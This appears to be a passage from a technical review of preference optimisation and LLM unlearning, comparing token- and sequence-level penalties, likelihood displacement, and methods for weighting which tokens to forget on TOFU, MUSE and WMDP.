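Ren and Sutherland looked for these effects in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets and tracked the log-probability of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. The responses included paraphrases of the preferred and rejected responses, answers to other questions, and scrambled sentences.

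During ordinary training on the preferred responses, paraphrases of those responses became slightly more likely at first, even though they were not in the training data. They later became less likely as the model concentrated probability on the exact wording it was trained on.

DPO lowered the probability of nearly everything. Rejected responses fell fastest, followed by their paraphrases and then by paraphrases of the preferred responses. The preferred responses also ended up falling, but the most slowly. The difference between the two sets of paraphrases shows that the training signal carried over to related wording.

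The missing probability went to the model's most likely token at each position. Ren and Sutherland fed the model each preferred response and added up the log-probability of the most likely next token at every position. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes over the data). These tokens don't form a reply that the model would write, because each is predicted from the dataset's text instead of the most likely tokens before it. But the rise means that the predictions became much more peaked, which Ren and Sutherland suggest can lead to repetitive output.

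Their remedy was to train the model, before DPO, to produce the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that the later penalty would fall on text the model found likely. With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this slowed the decline in other responses' probability. ChatGPT preferred the new model's replies to the standard model's in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four epochs. Claude's preference was weaker, at 52% after two epochs and 60% after four. These comparisons exclude degenerate replies, which were less common with the new method.

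DPO's shrinking weight should limit squeezing too, but Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that it shrinks too late. A rejected response can already be very unlikely while its weight is still large enough to cause squeezing. They multiply the rejected response's part of the loss by

σ( (average log-probability per token − floor) / τ )

which approaches zero once the response is well below a chosen floor, with τ setting how abruptly this happens. Since an already improbable response then adds little to the measured gap, the loss also keeps training the preferred response. On a 72-billion-parameter model for describing images, the full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with 136.9 for DPO and 136.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. It also changed the supervised stage before DPO, though Zhang and colleagues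 credit the weight with most of the gain.

### When the preferred response loses

The probability of preferred responses can fall while the preference loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and argued that the fall itself may not matter. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

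Their smallest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. They first trained each model normally on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
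| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

This can happen because all the logits depend on the same hidden state, so DPO cannot raise the preferred token's logit and lower the rejected one's in isolation. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus the unembedding of "Never", which changes every other logit too.

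Suppose each unembedding has two numbers, one for disagreement and one for emphasis: (2, 1) for "No", (2, 2) for "Never" and (−2, −1) for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves (0, −1), because their shared disagreement cancels out. A step of size 1 in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +1. If their probabilities started at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, they end at 0.41, 0.08 and 0.51. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

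Razin and colleagues prove the general version. For one-token answers, the preferred token falls more if its unembedding is similar to the rejected token's, and if other likely tokens have unembeddings that point in the direction of the difference. For longer responses, the hidden states matter too. Their measure of this is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden states over all positions of the preferred response and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one, then

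CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and ‖ ‖ is length. A high score means that the model represents the two responses in similar ways. The derivation simplifies a good deal. It treats each context's hidden state as a free parameter, so different contexts share only the unembeddings, and it replaces coefficients that vary between −2 and 2 with 1.

The score nevertheless worked well on real data. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by CHES and trained separate models on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. For every model they tried, higher scores meant a larger fall in the probability of the preferred responses, while training on pairs with low scores made those responses more likely. Neither the number of edits between the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted this. The score depends partly on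 length, since nearly all hidden states have a positive inner product with each other, so a rejected response that is longer than the preferred one tends to raise the score.

Similar pairs may not be the only cause. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Kim, Bai and colleagues took one DPO step on a single pair. The preferred response and another response similar in meaning to it gained probability, the rejected response lost probability, and unrelated responses hardly changed. When they took a step on a whole batch, many preferred responses lost probability, which they attribute partly to spillover between examples with related meanings. The single-pair result covers only one step, whereas the one-prompt experiments recorded the largest fall over a whole training run. Displacement is also not inevitable. *Stable Preference Optimization*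 (2025) proves that DPO can shift probability to unwanted responses that started out likely, but in its own test run the preferred responses gained probability on average.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B that already refused most unsafe prompts, and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, the model wrote two responses. A judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not, and a refusal counted as preferred over a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

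After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on unseen prompts were similar. The training had no competing goal of helpfulness, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly penalized refusals, much like the "No" and "Never" experiment. Choosing between tied responses at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences weren't the cause. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful answers generally had higher CHES scores than mixed pairs. Training only on refusal pairs, or only on harmful pairs, also reduced refusals.

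Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Adding an ordinary training term on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on a separate dataset of human-labelled refusals and harmful answers caused no displacement. In practice, this means avoiding pairs in which the rejected response is nearly as good as the preferred one.

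Displacement can also do harm in tasks with few correct answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO lowered performance on mathematics and reasoning, and notes that when a correct answer loses probability in such tasks, there are few good alternatives to receive it.

### What this predicts for each kind of penalty

A penalty on "Halvorsen" alone should leave the rest of the sentence intact and move probability to alternatives, which may be another name, a vague phrase such as "a local man", or another way of referring to the same person. A penalty on the whole answer also lowers the probability of its ordinary words. These are usually the most likely tokens at their positions, so at first the next most likely ones should gain, such as "indicate" in place of "show". Some rewordings that still contain the name could therefore become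 more likely, unless the penalty also makes the name sufficiently less likely in them.

Once the text is improbable, the shape of the loss matters more than whether it applies to single tokens or whole sequences. Gradient ascent should cause squeezing at every position it penalises, which is twelve positions if it penalises the whole Halvorsen answer and one if it penalises only the name. A saturated loss should cause little squeezing in either case.

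Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found failures of both kinds with sequence-level penalties. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to forget 10% of the authors in the TOFU dataset. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about one author's parents by repeating the word "always". After NPO, it remained fluent but still revealed what it was meant to forget. When asked which language another author writes in, the original model had said that she writes in English to reach a global audience. The NPO-trained model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The ROUGE score fell from 1.00 to 0.20 even though both answers gave the same language.

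Li and colleagues attribute the second failure to squeezing, arguing that the penalty moves probability from the exact answer to its paraphrases. The fact's survival alone doesn't establish this. The paraphrase may also have lost probability, but less than the original did, as happened to paraphrases of rejected responses in Ren and Sutherland's experiments. A model with no knowledge of the author could also plausibly guess English.

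They propose two remedies. The token-level remedy splits the penalty between the unwanted token and the tokens to which the model currently gives the highest probability. In the three-token example, giving half of the penalty to "a" would change the probabilities from 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 to 0.685, 0.310 and 0.005. The name still loses half its probability, and "one" now gains. The sequence-level remedy samples the model's own high-confidence answers and adds them to the forget set. The penalty then falls on likely text, where squeezing is mild, and applies directly to paraphrases. Li and colleagues report that both remedies balanced forgetting and retention better than earlier methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

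Weighted gradient ascent, an existing token-level method, multiplies each token's penalty by a power of the token's current probability. With a power of 1, the push on the token's logit is p(1 − p), so it shrinks as the token becomes improbable, as it does in unlikelihood training. There is evidence that this works better than NPO, which weights whole responses. Both methods weaken the penalty as training proceeds, so the comparison favours weakening it separately for each token.

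Experiments on mathematics problems give the clearest evidence that coarse penalties can be harmless. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models only on their own wrong solutions, penalising every token in them. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model then solved 94.0% of test problems in one attempt and 98.0% within 64 attempts. GRPO, which also learns from correct solutions, reached 93.9% and 98.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty alone did better than the other methods when the model had 256 attempts at each problem. The model's predictions stayed about as varied as before training, whereas rewarding only correct solutions quickly made them more uniform.

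This fits the squeezing account better than it seems to. The model samples the penalised text itself, so most of its tokens are likely. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the push on each token is again proportional to p(1 − p). The removed probability goes to other continuations that were already plausible under the model, and in mathematics some of these lead to the right answer. The result is less encouraging for removing dangerous knowledge, because the model's next most likely answer may be just as dangerous.

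Penalties probably help more at some positions than at others. According to *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), they work best where the model is uncertain, since they can steer it away from a wrong branch. Where the model is confident, penalising the whole response adds noise and may damage its language without correcting the error. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) reports a mild form of displacement in GRPO, in which correct answers gain little probability or lose some. Ren attributes this to tokens in wrong answers that training shouldn't penalise.

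Changing the loss can prevent much of the displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked the preferred responses that had lost probability in the first epoch. In one setting, 99.6% of them kept losing probability through the fourth epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2% under an alternative called SquaredPO. In another, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%.

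But keeping the probability of the preferred responses steady may not protect everything else. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on financial tasks using DPO with an added supervised term on the preferred responses. The preferred responses stayed about as likely as before, so there was almost no displacement in the usual sense. At least 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected responses came from the rejected ones, whose tokens became about 1.2 million times less likely on average.

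Yuan then tested three tasks, with eight training runs for each result:

| Task | Examples in the preference data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields from a filing | No | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Writing a tool call | Yes | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Choosing one of five labels for a query | No | 93.8% | 63.6% |

Some of the labelling failures were invented labels, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", which has the format of a valid label but isn't one of the five. Invented labels peaked at 20% of answers partway through training and then fell to 11%, while valid but wrong labels rose to 26%. Most of the preference pairs taught the model to favour long, detailed answers, so Yuan suggests that tasks with very different formats suffer most. Three tasks are too few to establish this, and the extraction task may have been protected because it shared companies and document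 sections with the training data. Yuan also didn't test a version without the supervised term, so the damage could have come from the penalty, the training on preferred text, or both.

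## Finding the tokens that deserve the penalty

To penalise only the unwanted tokens, a developer has to know which ones they are. A text search can find a name, but neither TOFU nor WMDP marks the words to forget. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score tokens automatically. Most of them start from gradient ascent and minimise

Σₜ wₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the token weight.

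One question in TOFU is which genre the Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim mostly wrote in. The dataset's answer is "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired." Only the last two words answer the question. The other words repeat the question or supply grammar, so a good scoring method should give "Love" and "Inspired" high weights and the rest low ones.

### Confidence and entropy

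The signal that takes the least compute is p, the probability the model currently gives the token. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which sets the weight w = p^β to counteract gradient ascent's strong push on tokens that are already improbable.

They also proposed token-wise NPO, which computes NPO's weight separately for each token:

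w = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

A fall in the probability of "Love" then no longer weakens the penalty on "Inspired".

Neither of these weights depends on what a token means. They track how much forgetting is left to do, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, call saturation. They distinguish it from importance, which is how much a token contributes to the unwanted fact. To study importance, they labelled the key words in TOFU by hand, with four people reviewing each answer. The key words tended to have lower probabilities than the other words in the same answer, so Yang and colleagues replaced the hand labels with 1 − p. Some of that difference may have come from the unlearning itself, since they measured it while the model was being trained to forget those words. Their method, SatImp, combines both ideas:

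w = p^β₁ (1 − p)^β₂

With the usual settings of β₁ = 5 and β₂ = 1, the weight is highest at p = 5/6 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, argue that p leaves out useful information, because a word with one serious rival can have the same probability as a word with a hundred weak ones. Their method, entropy-guided token weighting (ETW), uses the entropy of the model's whole prediction at each position:

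H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Each token's weight is its H divided by the average H over the answer, so the weights in an answer with n tokens add up to n.

Suppose that the model gives "of" a probability of 0.999 and "predominantly" 0.95, and that one alternative gets all the remaining probability in each case. "Love" also has 0.95, but its remaining 0.05 is spread evenly over a hundred other words. The scores before unlearning are then:

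| Word | WGA weight (β = 1) | SatImp weight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of" | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| "predominantly" | 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.20 |
| "Love" | 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.43 |

Token-wise NPO would give all three words a weight of 1 because the model still matches the reference model, so only entropy distinguishes "Love" from "predominantly".

Koh and colleagues found that, of seven methods, only ETW singled out "Love Inspired" in the real answer. Two of the others used a grammar tool to select nouns or named entities, and also selected words repeated from the question, such as the author's name.

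Entropy is less reliable on longer answers. One TOFU answer says that an author's parents both had respectable professions, the mother as a waitress and the father as an optometrist. ETW gave high weights to "Wait" and "Opt", the first pieces of the two job titles, but Yüce and colleagues found that it also gave weight to "respectable", "both" and "had". Entropy can be high because several facts are plausible or because there are several plausible ways to phrase the same fact. A thoroughly memorised fact can also have low entropy.

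### A loss with a floor

Training can either hold the factor p^β constant when computing the gradient or differentiate through it. Koh and colleagues write WGA, SatImp and token-wise NPO with the weight held constant. For WGA, the coefficient on the token is then −p^β, which shrinks in magnitude as the token becomes improbable but always pushes its probability down.

Yüce and colleagues instead treat the whole expression as the loss and differentiate all of it:

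ℓ(p) = p^β log p

This saturated loss is zero at p = 1 and approaches zero as p falls towards 0. Its derivative, p^(β−1) (1 + β log p), is zero when log p = −1/β, so the loss reaches its minimum of −1/(eβ) at p = e^(−1/β).

The setting β now determines where the penalty stops. The minimum is at a probability of 0.37 for β = 1, 0.14 for β = 0.5 and 0.007 for β = 0.2. For β = 0.5, the two versions give these coefficients:

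| Probability of the token | Weight held constant | Whole loss differentiated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.95 | −0.90 |
| 0.5 | −0.71 | −0.46 |
| 0.135 | −0.37 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.10 | +0.13 |

Once the token's probability falls below the value that minimizes the loss, training on the fully differentiated loss raises it again. This protects against collapse, but a developer who wants a name to appear less than 1% of the time needs a β of about 0.2 or lower. Two programs that implement "p^β log p" can also behave quite differently, depending on whether they hold the weight p^β constant when computing the gradient.

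### Masking the question

Wu and Zhou look for tokens whose probability depends on the question. Their method, TokenUnlearn, masks every noun in the question and measures how far the log-probability of each answer token moves:

Δ = | log p(token | original question) − log p(token | masked question) |

The method rescales Δ and the entropy H from 0 to 1 within each answer, then combines them as φ = 0.7Δ + 0.3H. Hard selection penalises only the 20% of tokens with the highest φ. Soft weighting penalises every token, with weights proportional to exp(φ/0.5). Since φ lies between 0 and 1, the largest soft weight in an answer is at most e² (about 7.4) times the smallest, so grammar words still receive a substantial penalty.

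Masking may pick out the wrong words in the Al-Hashim answer. With the author's name missing from the question, the model can hardly predict "Aysha" when it first comes up in the answer, so this word gets a high Δ even though it reveals nothing. TokenUnlearn doesn't mask the answer, so the model has already read the author's name and the word "genre" there by the time it reaches "Love", and the probability of "Love" may barely change. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that the quality of the scores depends on what they mask, but they don't check the scores against hand-labelled words.

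### Asking another model

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Targeted Information Forgetting (TIF), a framework that uses a second model to divide each answer into unwanted words and general words. In one version, ChatGPT reads the question and answer and lists the unwanted words. In the other, a small model called DistilBERT guesses each word of the answer from the words around it. The words it guesses correctly count as general, and the rest count as unwanted.

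The two versions can mark different tokens. In an answer stating that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, ChatGPT marked only the place. DistilBERT also marked the author's name because it failed to predict it, even though the name was in the question. For Al-Hashim, ChatGPT would presumably mark only "Love Inspired".

ChatGPT's labels gave a better balance between forgetting and utility on TOFU, but they are harder to use elsewhere. A developer removing private information would have to send it to another company. Samples in the books part of the MUSE benchmark, at about 175,000 words, were also too long for ChatGPT to read at once, so Zhou and colleagues used DistilBERT for all of MUSE.

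### Conflict with the retain set

Yüce and colleagues call a token forget-specific if the model can make it improbable without doing worse on the retain set. "Love" after a description of Al-Hashim's work is forget-specific because nothing in the retain set requires it. Answers about other authors need "of" after "the genre", so making that token improbable would worsen performance on the retain set.

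Their method, Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), learns the scores during unlearning. It gives each token a score

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−⟨w, h⟩))

where h is the model's hidden state at that token and w is a single learned list of numbers shared by all tokens. Since w starts at zero, every token starts with a score of 0.5. Training then alternates between updating the model with the scores fixed and updating w with the model fixed. One extra term keeps the average score near a chosen budget ρ, and another pushes each score towards 0 or 1.

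The retain loss doesn't contain the scores, so it affects them only through the model. During model updates, the forget loss lowers the probability of both "Love" and "of", but retain-set training keeps restoring "of". The forget loss on "Love" therefore falls further. In the next update of w, raising the score of "Love" reduces the total loss more than raising the score of "of", and the budget prevents both scores from being high.

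In their main experiments, Yüce and colleagues also put the score into the exponent, so the forget loss becomes g p^(βg) log p. They report that this softens the updates on uncertain tokens and stabilises early training. It also moves the minimum to p = e^(−1/(βg)). At β = 0.5, the minimum is at 0.14 for a token with a score of 1 and at 0.018 for a token with a score of 0.5. An uncertain token starts with a gentler penalty but is pushed towards a lower probability, which seems undesirable if its score stays uncertain.

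The learned scoring carried over to two new answers about real people. The scorer gave high scores to "Michael", "Phelps" and "swimming" in one answer and to the names of Barack Obama's dogs in the other, and low scores to most of the filler.

### How well the scores match human judgement

Yüce and colleagues compared the scores with the unwanted words that Zhou and colleagues had labelled in TOFU. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a random unwanted token scores higher than a random token from the rest of the same answer (50% for guessing).

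| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Saturation, as in WGA | 33 |
| Comparison with auxiliary models or probability masks | 54–63 |
| Importance, entropy or a noun mask | 67–68 |
| ATWU | 75 |

Saturation does worse than guessing because fluent models assign the highest probability to grammar and repeated words. Ranking tokens by 1 − p reverses the ranking by p, so it would score 67, about the same as entropy. Even ATWU ranks an ordinary word above an unwanted one a quarter of the time.

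Koh and colleagues ran a similar test with Yang and colleagues' hand labels. Entropy beat every other method they tried, including 1 − p, by at least 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best score based on confidence alone was 0.66. Entropy barely beat 1 − p in Yüce and colleagues' test, which suggests that the ranking depends on who labelled the words or on details such as the temperature used to compute entropy.

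Matching human labels well doesn't guarantee good unlearning. In Yüce and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent on exactly the labelled tokens did slightly worse than WGA, which used no labels and whose weights rank tokens worse than chance. WGA's weights are still useful because they control when training stops.

### What the theory assumes

Wu and Zhou argue mathematically for penalising fewer tokens. They assume that some directions of change in the model's parameters remove the unwanted knowledge, while all directions perpendicular to these only damage other abilities. The signal of an update is the squared length of its part along the useful directions, and the noise is the squared length of the rest. If only K of an answer's T tokens matter, and the other tokens cause most of the noise, then penalising only the K tokens that matter improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of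 order T/K. In the Al-Hashim answer, two of the twelve words matter, so the factor is about six.

Much of this conclusion follows directly from the assumptions. Wu and Zhou assume that the average gradient of every relevant token lies entirely along the useful directions, and that the average gradient of every other token is perpendicular to them. Under these assumptions, penalising "of" contributes nothing to forgetting on average, and penalising "Love" does no damage on average. But an update can also change probabilities in other contexts and for other tokens. Lowering the probability of "Love" here can also lower it in a sentence about romance, and lowering the probability of "genre of" may make the answer itself less likely.

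The proof also has a gap, because it divides the upper limits on the noise with and without token selection, and that ratio can differ from the actual reduction in noise. If the true noise is 3 without selection and 2 with it, and the limits are 10 and 2, the limit falls fivefold but the noise falls by only a third. And because TokenUnlearn selects a fifth of the tokens by default, if all tokens are about equally noisy, the limit falls only fivefold, however few of them matter.

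Yüce and colleagues prove that their criterion can find the right tokens. For any set A of tokens in the forget set, they define the retain conflict

κ(A) = min over θ of [ R(θ) − R* + Σ_{i in A} (ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓ_min) ]

where θ is the model's parameters, R is the retain loss, R* is its lowest possible value, and ℓ_min is the lowest possible forget loss on any token. The conflict is the smallest total shortfall the model can achieve when it tries to keep the retain set and forget the tokens in A. It needs a forget loss with a minimum, so it works with the saturated loss but not with plain gradient ascent.

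The theorem assumes that the tokens divide into two groups, forget-specific and structural. It also assumes that forgetting all the forget-specific tokens together creates a conflict of at most ε, while forgetting even one structural token creates a conflict of at least ε + δ, for some positive δ. The developer chooses how many tokens to penalise. If that number is no larger than the true number of forget-specific tokens, the best solution contains only forget-specific tokens. If the two numbers are equal, it contains all of them.

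A selection made up only of forget-specific tokens has a conflict of at most ε. Adding tokens to a set never reduces its conflict, so any selection with a structural token in it has a conflict of at least ε + δ and can't be the best.

The weak point is the assumption that the tokens divide cleanly, as Yüce and colleagues partly concede. A large network can learn exceptions, so it could stop writing "of" in sentences about Al-Hashim and keep writing it everywhere else, with almost no effect on the retain set. Then "of" would also have a low conflict, and the two groups would no longer be separate. In practice, training takes limited steps from the original model, and changes tend to spill over into similar contexts, so ATWU may separate the tokens better than a search over all possible parameters would. The theorem doesn't cover that process or the version with the score in the exponent, and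 it requires the developer to estimate how many tokens are forget-specific.

### When one label per response is enough

A developer may not need to label tokens to learn which ones matter. DPO's loss depends on two sums, one over the tokens of the preferred response and one over the tokens of the rejected response, and each term has the form

β log [ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

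Each term can be read as a reward for one token. A single comparison specifies only which sum should be larger, so it can't show which token made a response bad, but many comparisons together can. If "of" occurs in preferred and rejected responses alike, while "Halvorsen" occurs only in rejected ones, the updates to the reward for "of" largely cancel and those for "Halvorsen" add up. This fails if two words always occur together, because the labels can't show which of them made the responses bad.

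According to Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, later work by Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO does assign some credit to individual tokens in this way. Liu and colleagues use this to produce explicit token weights from response labels alone. They train one model with DPO on a preference dataset and a second model on the same dataset with the labels swapped. The weight of each token is

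w = k exp( μ log [π₊ / π₋] )

where π₊ and π₋ are the probabilities that the two models give the token, and k and μ are constants. The method also limits the logarithm to a fixed range, so that no token can dominate. In preferred responses μ is positive, so the tokens that the first model favours get the most weight. In rejected responses μ is negative, and the weight goes to the tokens that the second model favours.

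DPO with these weights did better than the comparison methods on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation. Training the two models with DPO also gave better weights than prompting one model in two ways or fine-tuning separate models on the preferred and rejected responses. Response labels therefore contained enough information to find useful token weights, but the improvement over ordinary DPO suggests DPO doesn't make full use of that information by itself.

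Unlearning rarely provides such comparisons, since a forget set contains only unwanted responses. A developer can't tell from the Al-Hashim answer alone that "Love" should be penalized rather than "genre". The contrast has to come from elsewhere, such as a second version of the answer with a different genre or, in ATWU, the retain set.

### Do better weights give better unlearning?

Yang and colleagues ran one of the few tests that vary granularity and little else. They computed weights from p^β for each token, then averaged them over groups of tokens, whole answers or whole training batches. With these weights, finer granularity generally gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention, and averaging over answers or batches made forgetting notably weaker. With weights based on 1 − p, finer granularity improved retention but weakened forgetting. Penalising only a fixed share of the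 tokens in each answer worked less well than giving every token a graded weight.

Labelling the unwanted words correctly isn't enough to protect the rest of the answer. Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the words that ChatGPT had marked as unwanted in TOFU's 5% split. Utility still fell by 74%, compared with about 86% under ordinary NPO (from 0.76 to 0.11). These runs seem to have used no retain data, which would explain why both falls were so large. The loss on the unpenalised general words also rose, as one would expect if the penalty spills over through shared parameters.

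Their remedy has two parts. The first is ordinary training on the general words, so these get a positive coefficient instead of zero. The second replaces NPO with a loss on the unwanted tokens' logits:

−(2/β) log σ( β × average of [z_ref − z] )

Here z is the token's current logit and z_ref is its logit in the original model. This loss directly lowers only the unwanted token's logit, so the other tokens all gain probability in the same proportion, which avoids the squeezing effect. However, a model could satisfy this loss by lowering every logit equally, which would not make the unwanted token any less likely.

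With ChatGPT's labels, the full method kept more than 85% utility on the 1% and 5% splits and 70% on the 10% split, where it also had the best forget quality of the methods tested. Zhou and colleagues reported each method's results at the epoch with its highest forget quality. A developer couldn't identify that epoch without a retrained model for comparison.

Results on MUSE were mixed. With retain-set training, the new method lowered the score for knowledge of the news articles from 63.7 to only 54.7, while NPO lowered it to 45.0. Both kept about the same amount of other knowledge. On the books, SimNPO removed slightly more of the unwanted knowledge than the new method and scored higher on retained knowledge, at 52.7 compared with 42.1. These runs used DistilBERT's labels, which may be partly to blame.

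TokenUnlearn has more consistent results. Wu and Zhou measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete exactly after reading the shortest opening that lets it do so. For TOFU's 10% split and Llama 2 7B, the table shows each method before and after they added hard selection:

| Method | Extraction strength, forgotten answers | Extraction strength, retained answers | Model utility |
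|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.42 → 0.63 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| WGA | 0.13 → 0.09 | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.21 → 0.08 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| RMU | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.52 → 0.59 |

The gradient-ascent row is the clearest evidence that selection helps. The NPO row is harder to interpret because Wu and Zhou's formula for the selected version compares each token separately with the reference model, which changes both the choice of tokens and the shape of the loss. Setting all the weights to 1 would give token-wise NPO, not the original NPO.

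Soft weighting sometimes did worse than plain NPO. On Llama 2 7B, it lowered utility from 0.60 to 0.55, although it also made the forgotten answers harder to extract. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, soft weighting scored 25.8% and plain NPO scored 25.5%, a negligible difference given that both are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Hard selection helped a little on WMDP, lowering NPO's biology score from 34.7% to 32.8% and raising its MMLU score from 54.8% to 56.9%.

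Koh and colleagues' results are less favourable to token weights. These are the results for TOFU's 10% split, with forget quality converted back to a p-value:

| Model | Forget quality, NPO | Forget quality, ETW | Loss of utility, NPO | Loss of utility, ETW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.09 | 0.32 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.08 | 0.47 | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 | 0.01 | 6.3% | 1.8% |

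ETW did better than NPO on the two smaller models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, ETW preserved more utility, but its forget quality fell below the usual threshold of 0.05, while NPO's was well above it. On the 5% split, NPO beat ETW on that model in both forget quality and utility. NPO also had the better average on Koh and colleagues' combined score, which multiplies the loss of utility by the negative logarithm of forget quality. NPO averaged 0.85 and ETW 1.87, where lower is better.

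The other token-level methods did much worse by this measure. WGA, SatImp, token-wise NPO and both grammar-based masks scored below 0.05 on the 10% split for all three models. NPO, which uses one weight for the whole answer, passed on all three.

Forget quality can miss how likely the answer words remain, though. Before unlearning, the 1-billion-parameter model gave them an average probability of 0.957. A model that had never seen the forgotten authors, which is the target for unlearning, gave them 0.415. After unlearning on the 10% split, the average was 0.415 with ETW, 0.422 with WGA and 0.568 with NPO, even though NPO passed the statistical test.

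In Yang and colleagues' results, whether SatImp outperforms NPO depends on the measure. On the 10% split with Llama 2 7B, SatImp lowered the extraction strength of forgotten answers to 0.01, compared with 0.10 for NPO, and kept slightly more of the retained answers. But its forget quality was much lower, at about 10⁻¹⁸ compared with 0.016 for NPO. Yang and colleagues consider forget quality unsuitable because it measures only the distance from a retrained model. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop the model from producing an answer, but if the model should behave as though it had never seen the data, suppressing answers far below the level of a retrained model is also a failure.

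Results on WMDP are largely inconclusive. Yang and colleagues, training without retain data, found that SatImp cut accuracy on the biology questions from 64.6% to 24.7%, while NPO cut it only to 52.6%. But SatImp also cut MMLU from 58.5% to 32.0%, not far above guessing, while NPO left it at 56.1%. Koh and colleagues made a fairer comparison by choosing versions of each method that all scored about 35% on MMLU, down from 45%. Accuracy on biology was then 36.5% with ETW, 37.3% with NPO and 39.8% with plain gradient ascent. With 1,273 biology questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so ETW's lead over NPO could easily be due to chance. Selecting named entities with a grammar tool matched ETW on biology and did slightly better on cybersecurity.

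## Which granularity carries over to unseen phrasings

Extraction strength and similar scores mostly check the wording that a model was trained to forget. If training has made the Halvorsen answer improbable, a user could still reword the question as "Who was the clinic's first transplant patient?", and the model could reword the answer as "It was Halvorsen, in March". The user could also ask what operation Halvorsen had, or what the clinic's first transplant patient did for a living. The answers to those questions follow from the removed fact or lead back to it.

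### What to expect from each signal

Rewording a question changes the context but not the name the model should avoid. Token-level and sequence-level penalties both carry over to contexts that the model represents similarly. But a sequence-level penalty acts mostly on the other words in the answer, so it should lower the name's probability less for the same total change to the model. Refusal training carries over only if the new question also makes the first word of the refusal likely. Otherwise, the model may give the old answer in full, because the loss didn't act on that answer's later words.

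A token-level penalty on the name "Halvorsen" should still apply to most rewordings that contain the name, but it can't stop a description that identifies Halvorsen without it. The model can avoid a sequence-level penalty more easily, by changing an ordinary word and keeping the name. A refusal that starts with the first word blocks every wording of the answer. Rejection sampling doesn't remove the phrasings that its filter misses.

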